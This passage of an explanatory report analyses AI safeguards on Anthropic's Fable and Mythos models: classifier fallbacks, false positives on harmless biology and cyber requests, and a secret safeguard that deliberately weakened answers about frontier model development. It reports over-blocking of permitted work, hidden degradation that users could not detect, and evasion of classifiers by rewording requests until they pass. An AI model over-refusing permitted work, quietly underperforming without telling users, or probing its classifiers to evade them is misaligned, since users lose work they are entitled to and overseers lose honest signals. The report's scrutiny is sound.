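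People who judge a model only by its answers may also mistake a fallback to another model for a decline in the model itself. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Anthropic suspended access to both models in June because of US export controls, and that Fable returned on July 1 with an additional classifier. Some users then complained that the model had become less intelligent. According to paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, an outside benchmark soon established that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

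### Retraining, and what changed by November

On August 7 Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. It had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent across its products. Users could now expect Fable itself to explain laboratory results, discuss symptoms and answer students' questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

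For every 1,000 biology fallbacks in June, the new classifier would produce about 150 on the same conversations. Not all of the other 850 were detection errors, because the old classifier was supposed to catch almost everything about biology. Anthropic changed both the rule and the classifier's ability to apply it.

The 85 percent reduction in fallbacks also doesn't show that the classifier still catches harmful requests, because switching it off would have eliminated fallbacks altogether. Anthropic says it checked that the new version would still generally catch these requests and research that could be used for good or harm, but the announcement gives no detection rate before or after the change. It doesn't state what share of all biology requests still fell back either, which would matter more to a user than the size of the reduction.

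Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Paddo reports that, by Anthropic's count, its cybersecurity safeguards blocked 60 percent fewer harmless requests. Anthropic also began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code. The company explains in its system card that it still kept a wider safety margin because the model was more capable at hacking. The classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

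That margin was visible in Anthropic's benchmark results. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer set of 66 tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent. In a footnote, Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". paddo points out that the tasks involve subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and graphics processors, and that none is about hacking. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The footnote also suggests that customers received a more precise classifier than the one tested.

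On two other benchmarks, Anthropic gave Fable a zero for every task on which the safeguards intervened. These scores probably overstate what app users lose, because another capable model still attempts their request when it falls back. A zero is more accurate for developers who haven't turned on fallback.

Sending suspicious requests flagged by a classifier to a fallback model can reduce safety as well as quality. Anthropic's assessment, which paddo quotes, found Fable 5.1 with its safeguards "slightly less aligned" than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

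The basic arrangement was the same when Fable 5.2 was released on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable still has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and that organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through recently expanded verification programmes. Checking who is asking reduces false positives in a way that retraining can't, because two people may send the same words for different reasons. But this check doesn't help students or independent researchers who have no organisation to apply through.

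With the safeguards still in place, the price fell from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens, and the new models could write up to 30 percent faster. The cost of running the safeguards can't be inferred from these prices, which also reflect changes to the model, its hardware and the company's margins.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, which made it less helpful with frontier model development, such as building the infrastructure to train a very large language model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original passage from the system card. Fable would keep answering these requests, but less well, without switching to another model or telling the user that anything had changed. The card listed three possible methods: changing the prompt, adding steering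 vectors to the activations, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of additional weights.

In this case Anthropic set out to lower the quality of the text for one kind of request, whereas most developers of steering and control models try to preserve it. Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. It estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, also quotes Anthropic as predicting "minimal behavioral impact" apart from the intended loss of quality.

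The revised system card says that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5. Anthropic discusses these as a possible welfare concern because they came with apparent distress. The failures also fit the experiments in which steering harmed unrelated abilities, though the card doesn't say which of the three methods caused them. Anthropic reports that the model showed no more apparent distress with the launched version than without the safeguard, but that comparison doesn't measure how well the model reasoned.

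Researchers objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me" is misaligned. He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier and a visible fallback, as it did for other subjects. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage", and others complained that Anthropic could keep using its best model for research that it was hindering elsewhere, as Goldman reports. Critics also worried that academics couldn't benchmark the model, according to Understanding AI. A low score might reflect deliberately poor answers rather than the model's ability.

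The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would change the policy so that flagged requests visibly fell back to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust, because people can probe it by changing a request until it gets through. Since an invisible safeguard gives them no such feedback, the company could aim it more narrowly and release it sooner "with very few false positives". A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

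This reasoning is plausible, because a classifier that blocks only the clearest cases is easy to evade once people know its boundary, and widening that boundary blocks more harmless requests. But secrecy also removes the best outside check on the claim that false positives are rare. The journalist who asked about protein could report the mistake because the app announced it. Someone who received a deliberately weakened answer about training software would probably have blamed the model or the question, and so would not have reported a false positive to the company.

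### Filters for copied and abusive text

Companies also filter the kinds of text used in most of this report's experiments. GitHub has given users of Copilot, its coding assistant, a setting that withholds suggestions matching public code. Google's Gemini service for developers can end an answer early and give "recitation" as the reason. Microsoft's Azure service has let developers choose whether to hold text back until a filter has checked it or show it immediately while the filter runs.

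Anthropic's 1 percent overhead is a poor guide for these filters because it depends on the probe flagging only 5.5 percent of traffic as suspicious. A first check for toxicity might have to escalate much more, since rude or violent language also appears in novels, song lyrics, news reports and complaints about harassment. If it escalated 30 percent, the second classifier's compute would be about 15 on the scale in the earlier table, more than four times the total for Anthropic's system.

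A probe for copied text would have to detect from the model's activations that a passage belongs to someone else. A filter such as MemFree avoids that problem by looking for matches in a database, but a larger collection of protected works contains more ordinary phrases that could match by accident.

Two filters with the same false-positive rate can also do very different amounts of harm. A programmer who loses one Copilot suggestion can type the line or ask again, which is a smaller loss than having a chatbot's answer cut off halfway. To measure the harm, a company would have to track what users do after a false positive.
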